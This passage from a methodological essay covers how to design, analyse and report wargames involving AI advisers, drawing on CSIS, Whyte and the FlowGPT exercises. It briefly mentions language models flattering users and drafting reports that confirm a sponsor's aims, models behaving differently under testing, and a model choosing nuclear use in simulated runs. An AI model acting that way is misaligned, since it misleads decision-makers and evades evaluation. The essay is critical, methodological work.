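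If all 77 choices were independent, the usual test for two proportions would give:

z = (0.605 − 0.359) / √(0.481 × 0.519 × (1/39 + 1/38)) ≈ 2.2

A z above 1.96 counts as significant at the 5 per cent level, so the difference would just qualify. But the choices came from 29 people. A bold player tends to make three bold choices, and the second and third then add less information than choices by two new players would. Statisticians call this clustering and correct for it with the design effect:

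design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

In this formula, m is the number of choices per player and ρ is the correlation between choices by the same player. With three choices and an assumed correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1.6. Dividing z by the square root of 1.6 reduces it to about 1.7, below the threshold. The 0.3 is a guess. The true correlation could even be negative if players balanced one strong response with two mild ones, and z would then rise. The researchers could calculate the correlation from their records.

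Discussion between players weakens the evidence further, because choices made in the same room may not have been independent. The researchers ran two exercises, with between two and four separate rooms in total. If the choices of players in the same room had a correlation of only 0.05, z would fall to about 1.4 with four rooms or 1.2 with two. Having players choose privately before anyone spoke would have avoided this problem in round one, but not in later rounds.

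The result at level 3 also needs correcting for multiple comparisons, because the menu had six levels and a difference at any of them could have attracted attention. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 per cent threshold by the number of comparisons. With six comparisons, z would have to exceed about 2.6, and it does not, even if every choice was independent.

The stronger attacks in round three deserve more attention because CSIS found that difference significant, but it was one of six overall tests (counting the two rounds of risk ratings separately). If knowledge of the AI had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would still be about one in four. The players had also been talking for a long time by round three. Those who did not know the rival's AI argued for "escalating to de-escalate", and one persuasive colonel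 could have convinced a whole room. If there were four rooms, the two most aggressive would have the same version of the estimate one time in three by chance alone.

The round-three result is a good hypothesis for a larger experiment, which should specify it in advance. The players' discussions are already useful. Players who knew the rival's AI described sending signals to its algorithms as well as its leaders, and some in the other group feared that cutting Purple State's communications would leave its software giving worse advice based on old data.

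### The teams in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports results from a much larger experiment, the International Crisis War Game, which 580 people in 115 teams played between 2018 and 2020. (The paper's list of sessions adds up to 117 teams.) The experiment is about cyberattacks on nuclear command systems rather than AI, but an AI experiment could use the same design.

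Each cabinet of four to six players wrote a response plan for each of two scenarios. In the first, a nuclear-armed neighbour seized a disputed region, and in the second it invaded. Nobody played the neighbour or adjudicated the plans.

The researchers randomly assigned each team an exploit, a vulnerability, both or neither. An exploit was a secret way into the neighbour's nuclear command system that could stop the neighbour from launching. A vulnerability meant that the neighbour had such a way into the team's own system.

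| Share of teams | Exploit only | Exploit and vulnerability | Vulnerability only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | 41% | 38% | 28% | 28% |
| Used nuclear weapons, second scenario | 21% | 11% | 0% | 0% |

This arrangement, called a factorial design, uses each team's results twice. Analysts compare the half of the teams that had an exploit with the half that did not, and they can then divide the same teams again to measure the effect of the vulnerability. An organiser studying AI could vary the source of a warning and whether an explanation is given in the same way, without doubling the number of teams.

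Even so, the evidence is stronger for nuclear use than for nuclear alert. If the four combinations were about equally common, the nuclear-alert figures compare about 58 teams that had an exploit with 58 that did not. The gap of about 11 or 12 percentage points gives a z of only 1.3, which chance could easily produce. The nuclear-use result depends on eight or nine teams, but all of them had the exploit. If the exploit made no difference, the chance that all eight would come from that half of the sample is about 1 in 256. The nuclear-use result also fits a hypothesis in the paper that overconfidence in a new technology leads to aggression.

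Schneider and colleagues made the exploit more powerful than a real one would probably be. They reasoned that if such an extreme capability changed nothing, they could rule out an important role for weaker ones. The same approach would work for an AI adviser. If cabinets ignore a tool that is right 99 times in 100, they will probably also ignore one that is right 80 times in 100. However, an effect found with an extreme treatment may disappear with a realistic one.

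Players did not always accept the conditions the researchers set. In the second scenario, just over 30 per cent of the teams without an exploit put one into their plan anyway. Many teams with a vulnerability planned to repair it, although according to their handout nobody knew how. If players in an AI experiment behave like this, some cabinets in the group without AI will order their staff to consult an AI, and the difference between the groups will shrink.

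A manipulation check can catch part of the problem by testing whether players noticed and understood the feature the researchers varied. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* mentions a related check on the scenario, a question that 97.5 per cent of players in an online version of the game answered correctly, compared with 73 per cent of people who read the same material in a survey. That suggests that playing makes people more attentive. But a player can understand the scenario and still misremember who had the exploit, so the question has to be about the treatment itself.

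Teams unsure whether their own nuclear command system would work mostly reported that the doubt restrained them, whereas in the CSIS findings, players who knew less about the rival's AI attacked harder. Doubt about one's own command system differs from uncertainty about a rival's AI, and a report that combined the two under "technological uncertainty" would hide the difference. More worryingly, some of the vulnerable teams planned to automate nuclear launch. Nobody had offered them an AI system, which is a good reason to let players write free-text responses as well as choose from a menu.

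### Whyte's attacks with and without AI

Christopher Whyte's *Artificial Intelligence and the “Great Machine” Problem* (2025) compares how national security professionals responded to a crisis driven by AI, one in which AI only assisted people, and one without AI. The CSIS games had no group without AI. According to the abstract, participants became wary and less assertive when AI shaped the main events, but not when it was absent or merely helped human analysts.

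The middle group makes this result more useful than a comparison of AI with no AI. AI assistance did not produce the caution, so the mere mention of AI is unlikely to explain it, and the role AI played seems to matter. But an attack run by AI is also unfamiliar, and it may leave players with nobody obvious to negotiate with or blame. A fourth group could face an equally strange attack by people, such as an unknown organisation using a new type of malware. If that group hesitated just as much, novelty would be a better explanation than AI.

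Whyte's later article "Bolts from the blue" suggests something similar. According to Whyte's school, the Wilder School at Virginia Commonwealth University, two large simulations compared no AI, AI as a decision aid and AI with the authority to decide. Participants hesitated and asked for more intelligence when AI was in charge. Whyte attributes this to a combination of uncertainties about what the technology can do, who commands it and who is morally responsible. An experiment that varies all three together cannot show which matters most.

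The 2025 study is better known for finding that a minority of participants, those who believed AI could fully replace their profession, did not show the usual caution. The VCU Wilder School writes that they responded "recklessly", a stronger claim than the abstract's, which is that the restraining effect disappeared. Whyte could assign people to a type of attack but not to a belief about their profession, so the participants who held this belief may also have differed from the rest in age, job or appetite for risk.

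Few participants held this belief, too. The school puts the whole sample at almost 700 Americans and Europeans, while the abstract mentions only decision-makers from across the United States. If a tenth of 700 held this belief, about 23 of them would have faced each type of attack, enough to reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more. The evidence that participants as a whole were cautious is therefore much stronger than the evidence that a few were reckless.

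### Planning the comparison for the cabinet exercise

An organiser wants to know whether officials in the missile crisis act too quickly on a warning because it comes from an AI. The organiser can test this in an experiment with the following steps.

1. Define the comparison and the outcome before the first session. For example: "Do cabinets disperse the bombers before a second source confirms the attack more often when the warning comes from an AI than when human analysts send the same warning?" Everything else that the organisers measure can suggest ideas for later experiments. Then read the versions side by side and remove any second difference, like the safety evaluation that came with the well-trained crew in the Hoover and Stanford game.

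2. Add a group with a non-AI adviser and a group with no AI or other adviser. In this case, some cabinets receive the warning from the AI, some receive it word for word from human analysts, and some see only the sensor readings. If cabinets act early with either adviser but not with the readings alone, they are responding to advice in general. If they do so only with the AI, the source matters. Both warnings should also include the same statement about whether a person has checked them. In two experiments on cyber conflict, Whyte (2023), in *Learning to trust Skynet*, found that decision-makers were willing to act on less information when they believed a human was involved.

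3. State the smallest effect of interest. The sponsor might decide that retraining officials would be worthwhile only if the AI raised the share of cabinets acting early by 25 percentage points, say from 30 to 55 per cent. This is a judgement about policy, and the organisers should obtain it before anyone has seen the results.

4. Count teams, not people, since each cabinet of five submits one plan. Detecting a rise from 30 to 55 per cent with 80 per cent power takes about 60 cabinets per group, which means 180 cabinets and 900 players for three groups. That is more than the International Crisis War Game recruited in two years, and it helps to explain why Rautenbach wants governments and funders to invest in experimental wargames. With only 20 cabinets per group, the share acting early would have to rise from 30 to about 73 per cent for the same chance of detection.

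5. Look for ways to get more information from each team. Organisers can ask each cabinet for its estimate of the chance of an attack before and after the warning. If the two estimates have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the first roughly halves the number of teams needed to compare the second, because the number shrinks in proportion to 1 − 0.7². Teams can also play several crises, provided their order varies (unlike the rounds in the European Leadership Network workshop) and the analysis treats one team's decisions as a cluster.

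6. Check that players understood the treatment. After the cabinet has decided, but before the debrief, each player answers two questions alone: "Who produced the warning?" and "Had anyone checked it?" If many players get them wrong in a trial game, the briefing needs rewriting. In the experiment itself, teams that answer wrongly should stay in the group to which chance assigned them. Careless teams may also be hasty teams, and removing them from one group more than another would undo the random assignment.

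7. Report a range, especially when the groups look alike. If 5 of 20 cabinets act early with human analysts and 6 of 20 with the AI, the difference is 5 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −23 to +33. The 25 points that would matter to the sponsor are still possible, so "the AI made no difference" would be wrong. If the numbers were 18 and 19 out of 60, the interval would run from about −15 to +18, and the organisers could tell the sponsor that any increase was probably smaller than 25 points.

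## Deciding which findings to rely on

A finding can pass every statistical check and still depend on a detail the designer invented. Suppose an experiment with 180 cabinets shows that officials disperse the bombers too early after an AI warning. The warning they saw read "85 per cent", a figure the designer chose, and they might have waited if it had read "30 per cent". The same sessions might also show that nobody in any cabinet knew who could call the bombers back, which would be a problem whatever the figure.

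### Three changes to the simulated AI

To tell such findings apart, an organiser can ask whether each one would change if the simulated AI had been more capable, less capable, or had failed in a different way. Weuve, Perla and colleagues (2004) suggest a similar check, with computer networks in mind, in *Wargame Pathologies*, a guide to how military wargames go wrong. They advise designers to ask whether any stand-in for a real system is more or less capable, and more or less reliable, than the original. They write that a poor stand-in invalidates the conclusions that depend on its accuracy. Other conclusions from the same game may therefore still be valid.

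Findings about *institutions* (who has authority, what the rules cover and who talks to whom) stay the same under all three changes. Findings that depend on a *capability level* change when the AI becomes stronger or weaker. For example, the finding that human analysts can check the adviser's warning in time may be true if the adviser gives six hours' notice and false if it gives ten minutes. Findings that depend on *AI behaviour* change when the system makes different mistakes, explains itself differently or responds differently to people.

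Robert Rubel of the US Naval War College describes a case of the last type in an essay that Weuve and colleagues append to their guide. In a large wargame, commanders shared a digital map of the battle. One symbol sometimes stood for several enemy units, but nobody had told the players. The umpires also fell behind, so units that the players had destroyed stayed on the map, contradicting reports in the text chat. The commanders decided that they could not trust the map at all. An analyst could easily have reported that commanders distrust shared digital maps, when these commanders had distrusted one map with two faults that the game had caused.

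Organisers should apply the test in play as well as in their imagination. They can ask players in the debrief which fact about the AI mattered most to a decision, then have a spare group replay the last turn with that fact changed. A finding that seems to belong to two types usually contains two claims, and it helps to separate them. For example, "The government has no threshold for declaring an AI emergency and should set one at 50 attacks a day" combines a claim about an institution with a number that depends on what the AI can do.

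### The FlowGPT exercises

Shamir and colleagues published findings in July 2026 from three tabletop exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe, AISI and Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, developed the exercises and based them on the 2026 International AI Safety Report. In each session, 15 to 20 officials played Cabinet members over two turns. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model that the government had backed and funded, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable open-weight model with few safety constraints, and the government lost its leverage over FlowGPT's developer.

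Shamir and colleagues write that six issues dominated the discussions, but they list seven. Their separate list of priorities for crisis preparation has six entries. The table applies the test to all seven issues.

| Issue | Would a different AI change it? | Type of finding |
|---|---|---|
| When AI-enabled attacks amount to a national crisis | The lack of an agreed threshold would remain, but the right threshold would move | Institutional, except for the level |
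| How to act against a developer that the state has funded | Hardly, though the issue would not arise in a country without such a developer | Institutional |
| How to manage risks that the government cannot measure for itself | Partly, since a model that behaves differently under testing is harder to measure | Institutional and AI behaviour |
| How to prevent misuse of an open-weight model | Yes, because a weaker rival would leave more time to prepare | Capability level |
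| How to protect critical infrastructure | Yes for restricting access to the model, less so for rehearsing attacks on vital systems | Mostly capability level |
| How to use the crisis to improve institutions | Hardly | Institutional |
| Which countries to share threat intelligence with | Not much, though faster attacks leave less time to negotiate | Mostly institutional |

A very crude AI could have exposed the missing crisis threshold, even one described in a single sentence such as "Criminals using an AI tool have disabled forty hospitals this week." According to Shamir and colleagues, participants without clear triggers spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it, and they would probably have done the same if the tool had been somewhat better or worse. But if FlowGPT had blacked out the whole country on the first day, nobody would have needed to debate whether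 this was a crisis, and the gap might have gone unnoticed. The gap does not depend on the AI's abilities, but an exercise reveals it only if the attacks are worrying and not so severe that everyone agrees they are a crisis.

The finding is also easy to check outside the exercise by asking each of the three governments for its emergency plans. If a plan already contains a threshold that the officials had forgotten, that government needs training rather than a new rule.

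A judgement about restricting access to FlowGPT is much less secure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 criminal groups attack hospitals each month, and that 10 would break in without AI but 40 do with FlowGPT. Cutting off access could prevent up to 30 break-ins a month, and a Cabinet might accept a good deal of disruption to honest users for that. If FlowGPT raised the number only from 10 to 12, cutting off access would prevent at most 2. Now suppose that FlowGPT does raise the number to 40, but 80 of the groups can switch to an equally capable open-weight model. Without FlowGPT, those 80 would still succeed 40 per cent of the time and the other 20 would succeed 10 per cent of the time. That makes 34 break-ins, so cutting off access would prevent only 6.

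Officials who recommend a restriction are therefore responding to an assumption about how much the model helps criminals, and real measurements could replace that assumption. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (2026) describes an AISI-commissioned study of how much access to AI helps attackers below expert level. The second turn depends on the assumption that the open-weight rival matched FlowGPT. If it had lagged by the four to seven months that AISI found for two real open-weight models, a Cabinet could have used the time to repair vulnerable systems.

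Whether a state can cut off access to a model is an institutional question. In mid-2026, a US export-control directive required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which effectively disabled them for every customer, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). A European Cabinet may lack that power over a foreign company, but FlowGPT's developer depended on the government's support. Neither case shows how to cut off access to an open-weight model that criminals have already downloaded.

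### Four old faults and their AI versions

Some findings are unreliable for reasons that have little to do with the details of the AI. In October 2017, a working group of the Military Operations Research Society, a professional body for defence analysts, met to discuss what makes wargames valid. Half of the group listed the features of good games, while the other half worked out how to design a game that would deceive a decision-maker (Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues, 2017, *Validity and Utility of Wargaming*). The second half's methods included exaggerating what a system can do, making its advocates umpires and hiding the adjudication inside software that nobody could inspect.

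Downes-Martin and colleagues borrowed three risk factors from David Goodstein's work on scientific fraud. In nearly all cases, the culprits thought they already knew the answer, were under career pressure and worked in a field where nobody expects to reproduce an experiment exactly. All three are common in wargaming, although Downes-Martin and colleagues stress that they justify safeguards but do not prove deceit.

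Both this list of faults and the one from 2004 are based on practitioners' experience, so neither shows how common each fault is. The lists are also not independent, because Peter Perla and Stephen Downes-Martin worked on both. Even so, the faults are specific enough for an organiser to check for. The 2004 list is also discussed in an Atlantic Council piece on cyber wargames. Each of the four faults below has a version involving AI.

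**Sponsors' wishes.** A sponsor who wants a concept to succeed can influence the objectives, the choice of players and the final report. In an AI exercise, the sponsor might be the ministry buying the AI adviser, and the supplier might provide the adviser's accuracy figures. Downes-Martin and colleagues note that owners of a new technology are sometimes unwilling to commit to specific effects, so the designer has to guess. They recommend letting sponsors play the enemy, but never their own side or the umpire. A ministry official playing the enemy would try to fool the adviser, and will learn more about it that way than by defending it.

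The working group's definition of validity is weak on this point because it includes acceptance by the sponsor, and a sponsor who wanted good news would be satisfied with a rigged game. One member, Gil Cardona, even writes that a game should count as valid if its sponsor leaves satisfied and with the objectives met.

Public bodies also have an interest in what exercises find. One priority from the FlowGPT exercises was for governments to be able to evaluate AI independently, which is the work AISI does. The recommendation may well be right, but if the scenario gave players no way to test FlowGPT, their wish for one is weak evidence that real governments lack that ability.

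**Scenarios that force an outcome.** Weuve and colleagues warn of games built around a predetermined result, in which a player who tries hard to win breaks the game. An AI exercise has this fault if the system must turn against its makers, or must resolve the crisis, whatever the players do. The second turn of the FlowGPT crisis was designed to remove the government's leverage. That is a sensible way to make officials think about open-weight models, but a report could not then present the loss of leverage as a finding. Organisers can check for this fault before play by writing down every ending that players could reach. If all of them include a disaster caused by the AI, the disaster is part of the scenario.

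Software can force an outcome without anyone intending it. Rubel recalls a college wargame in which air commanders kept complaining about their results. The staff investigated and found that the simulation gave their aircraft only 25 per cent effectiveness at night, because the code was older than night-vision goggles and infrared imaging. An exercise that reuses last year's AI rules can go wrong in the same way. The players' complaints led the staff to the error, so organisers should investigate complaints before attributing them to distrust of AI.

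**Unsuitable players.** Weuve and colleagues write that when players do not know the equipment, the game may become about their reaction to it. Many exercises with an AI adviser run this risk, since how officials use a new tool at first is a poor guide to how they will use it once they know it well. Players in roles far above their experience also fall back on what they know. For example, a network engineer playing prime minister may focus on software patches. The senior officials in the FlowGPT exercises were probably close enough to Cabinet level, by the same reasoning that Weuve and colleagues would accept a former ambassador as president.

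Experienced players can also be unsuitable if they have learned to use cues that exist only in the game. One naval officer playing a training computer game kept his radars off until the computer switched from two-minute turns to 30-second turns. He knew from the switch that missiles were coming, so he turned on the radars and shot them down. A cabinet might similarly notice that the facilitator stands up just before every real alarm, and use that to identify the false ones. Its excellent record would then not show that it could spot false alarms in a real crisis.

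Weuve and colleagues use "declaring victory" to describe a report announcing that a game validated a concept. That conclusion can be written before the game starts, as when a slide titled "AI improves crisis decisions" is drafted before the first session. Language models make this easier to do. Booth (2025), in *Dangers and Benefits of Generative AI use in Wargaming*, warns that they flatter their users' ideas and may lack the context to identify important nuances when they write up findings. A model given the sponsor's aims along with the notes could produce a fluent report that confirms those aims. To guard against this, organisers can write down in advance which result would count against the concept; if they cannot think of one, the exercise is a demonstration rather than a test.

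### Replication or one well-played game

Wargamers disagree about how much of this scientific discipline their work needs. League and Dawson want analytic wargames to resemble experiments, with controlled variables, specific hypotheses and enough runs for statistics. Most of the self-described analytic games they reviewed had inadequate statistics, controls or allowance for bias. CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* calls for standards that let others replicate a game, including published methods, labelled data and an inventory of prompts. It cites a 2023 US Government Accountability Office study that found barriers to accessing wargame data.

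Weuve and colleagues take nearly the opposite view, arguing that treating wargames as scientific evidence is not generally useful. They think good analysis resembles history because it explains why people decided as they did. In their view, a game produces "issues raised, not lessons learned". An article in War on the Rocks likewise argues that when people play a game only once or twice, much of its value lies in how they decide. Rautenbach credits a single game, the famous 1983 wargame Proud Prophet, with helping to change American nuclear policy.

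Much of the disagreement disappears once the claim is specific. One game is enough to show that a problem exists. If a cabinet discovers that two ministers both believe they command the bombers, a second session adds little, and the next step is to read the law. Claims about how often something happens, or what causes it, need repetition and comparison. League and Dawson point out that games give players a strong bias towards action. If officials act rashly on an AI warning in a single session, analysts cannot separate the AI's influence from that bias.

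Three sessions are still a small sample. If a problem comes up in all three, the 95 per cent lower confidence limit on how often it would come up is the cube root of 0.05, or about 37 per cent. Even that figure assumes independent sessions with randomly chosen groups, which three groups of invited officials playing one scenario are not.

Running more sessions also makes problems more likely to be discovered. A problem that surfaces in 30 per cent of sessions has a 66 per cent chance of appearing at least once in three sessions, and a 97 per cent chance in ten. Ten sessions are feasible. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten RAND exercises about an AI-generated virus, with 119 participants in all.

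A game's influence does not prove its quality, though supporters of single games sometimes treat it as proof. Proud Prophet shocked its players, but a badly designed game can do that too. Supporters of replication can miss whatever their forms do not cover. A menu of set options, for example, would have missed the teams in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* that planned to automate nuclear launch. The CSIS proposal also relies on AI role players to make repeated games affordable. (One of its three authors works for Scale AI, an AI company.) Cheap repetition helps only if the players are suitable, and Booth warns that an AI opponent may play a predictable, "average" enemy. Repeated games against that enemy would not prepare players for an unusual one.

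Publishing a game's record is worthwhile on either view. Historians need it as much as statisticians do, and readers who doubt a single game can at least see what the players saw.

### What to publish about an AI exercise

A report should contain enough for a stranger to apply the test of the three changes. The following items are a reasonable minimum.

1. The purpose, who paid, who wrote the scenario, and which result would have counted against the sponsor's idea.

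2. The specification of the simulated AI as players met it, with any changes between sessions. Each finding should name the lines it depends on. For the early dispersal of the bombers, that would include the displayed 85 per cent.

3. The exact model version, settings and full prompts if a live model took part, including any model that served as umpire or helped to write the report.

4. Every ruling about the AI during play, with the reason for it. Weuve and colleagues list undocumented rulings among the failures of analysis, because an umpire may have allowed something impossible or forbidden something realistic.

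5. The questions about realism and trust, word for word, with separate answers for each professional group and the number of people who answered.

6. The number of teams and sessions as well as people, how the organisers recruited them, and any they left out of the analysis.

7. An expiry date for each finding. A capability finding should expire when the earliest assumption behind it is due for review. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that AI models could complete a 32-step attack on a company network much faster than the 20 hours a skilled person would need. A judgement that relied on attackers being slow would have expired by then. An institutional finding lasts until the institution changes, so "no agreed threshold" expires on the day a government adopts one.

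Full publication can conflict with the promise, standard in most professional military games, not to attribute remarks. Organisers make this promise because players behave differently when they know who will read the report. They can still publish the materials and each team's decisions without naming who said what, and can withhold the scenario until after the last session so that later players do not read it beforehand. For classified exercises, Downes-Martin and colleagues recommend safeguards that do not require public release, such as an independent review board and an outside archive that logs every change to the data. These safeguards matter because classification can hide a bad game from the people best able to criticise it.

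The last check is on the wording. The table gives the strongest sentence that several common kinds of evidence permit.

| Evidence | Strongest wording |
|---|---|
| In one session, officials could not say who may overrule the adviser, and the written rules do not cover it | "The rules do not settle who may overrule the adviser, and these officials did not know." |
| The same problem came up in three sessions with one scenario | "The problem came up in all three sessions. We do not know how common it is elsewhere." |
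| Officials chose to restrict a model with assumed abilities | "If a model could do this and criminals had no substitute, these officials would restrict it." |
| The AI failed because the script required it | "After this failure, most teams chose to retaliate." |
| Players rated the AI as realistic | "These participants found the AI realistic." |
| Enough randomly assigned teams played versions that differed in one feature | "In this exercise, explanations raised the share of teams acting early by 10 to 40 percentage points." |
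| A live model played the same game many times | "This version, with these prompts and rules, used nuclear weapons in 14 of 75 runs." |
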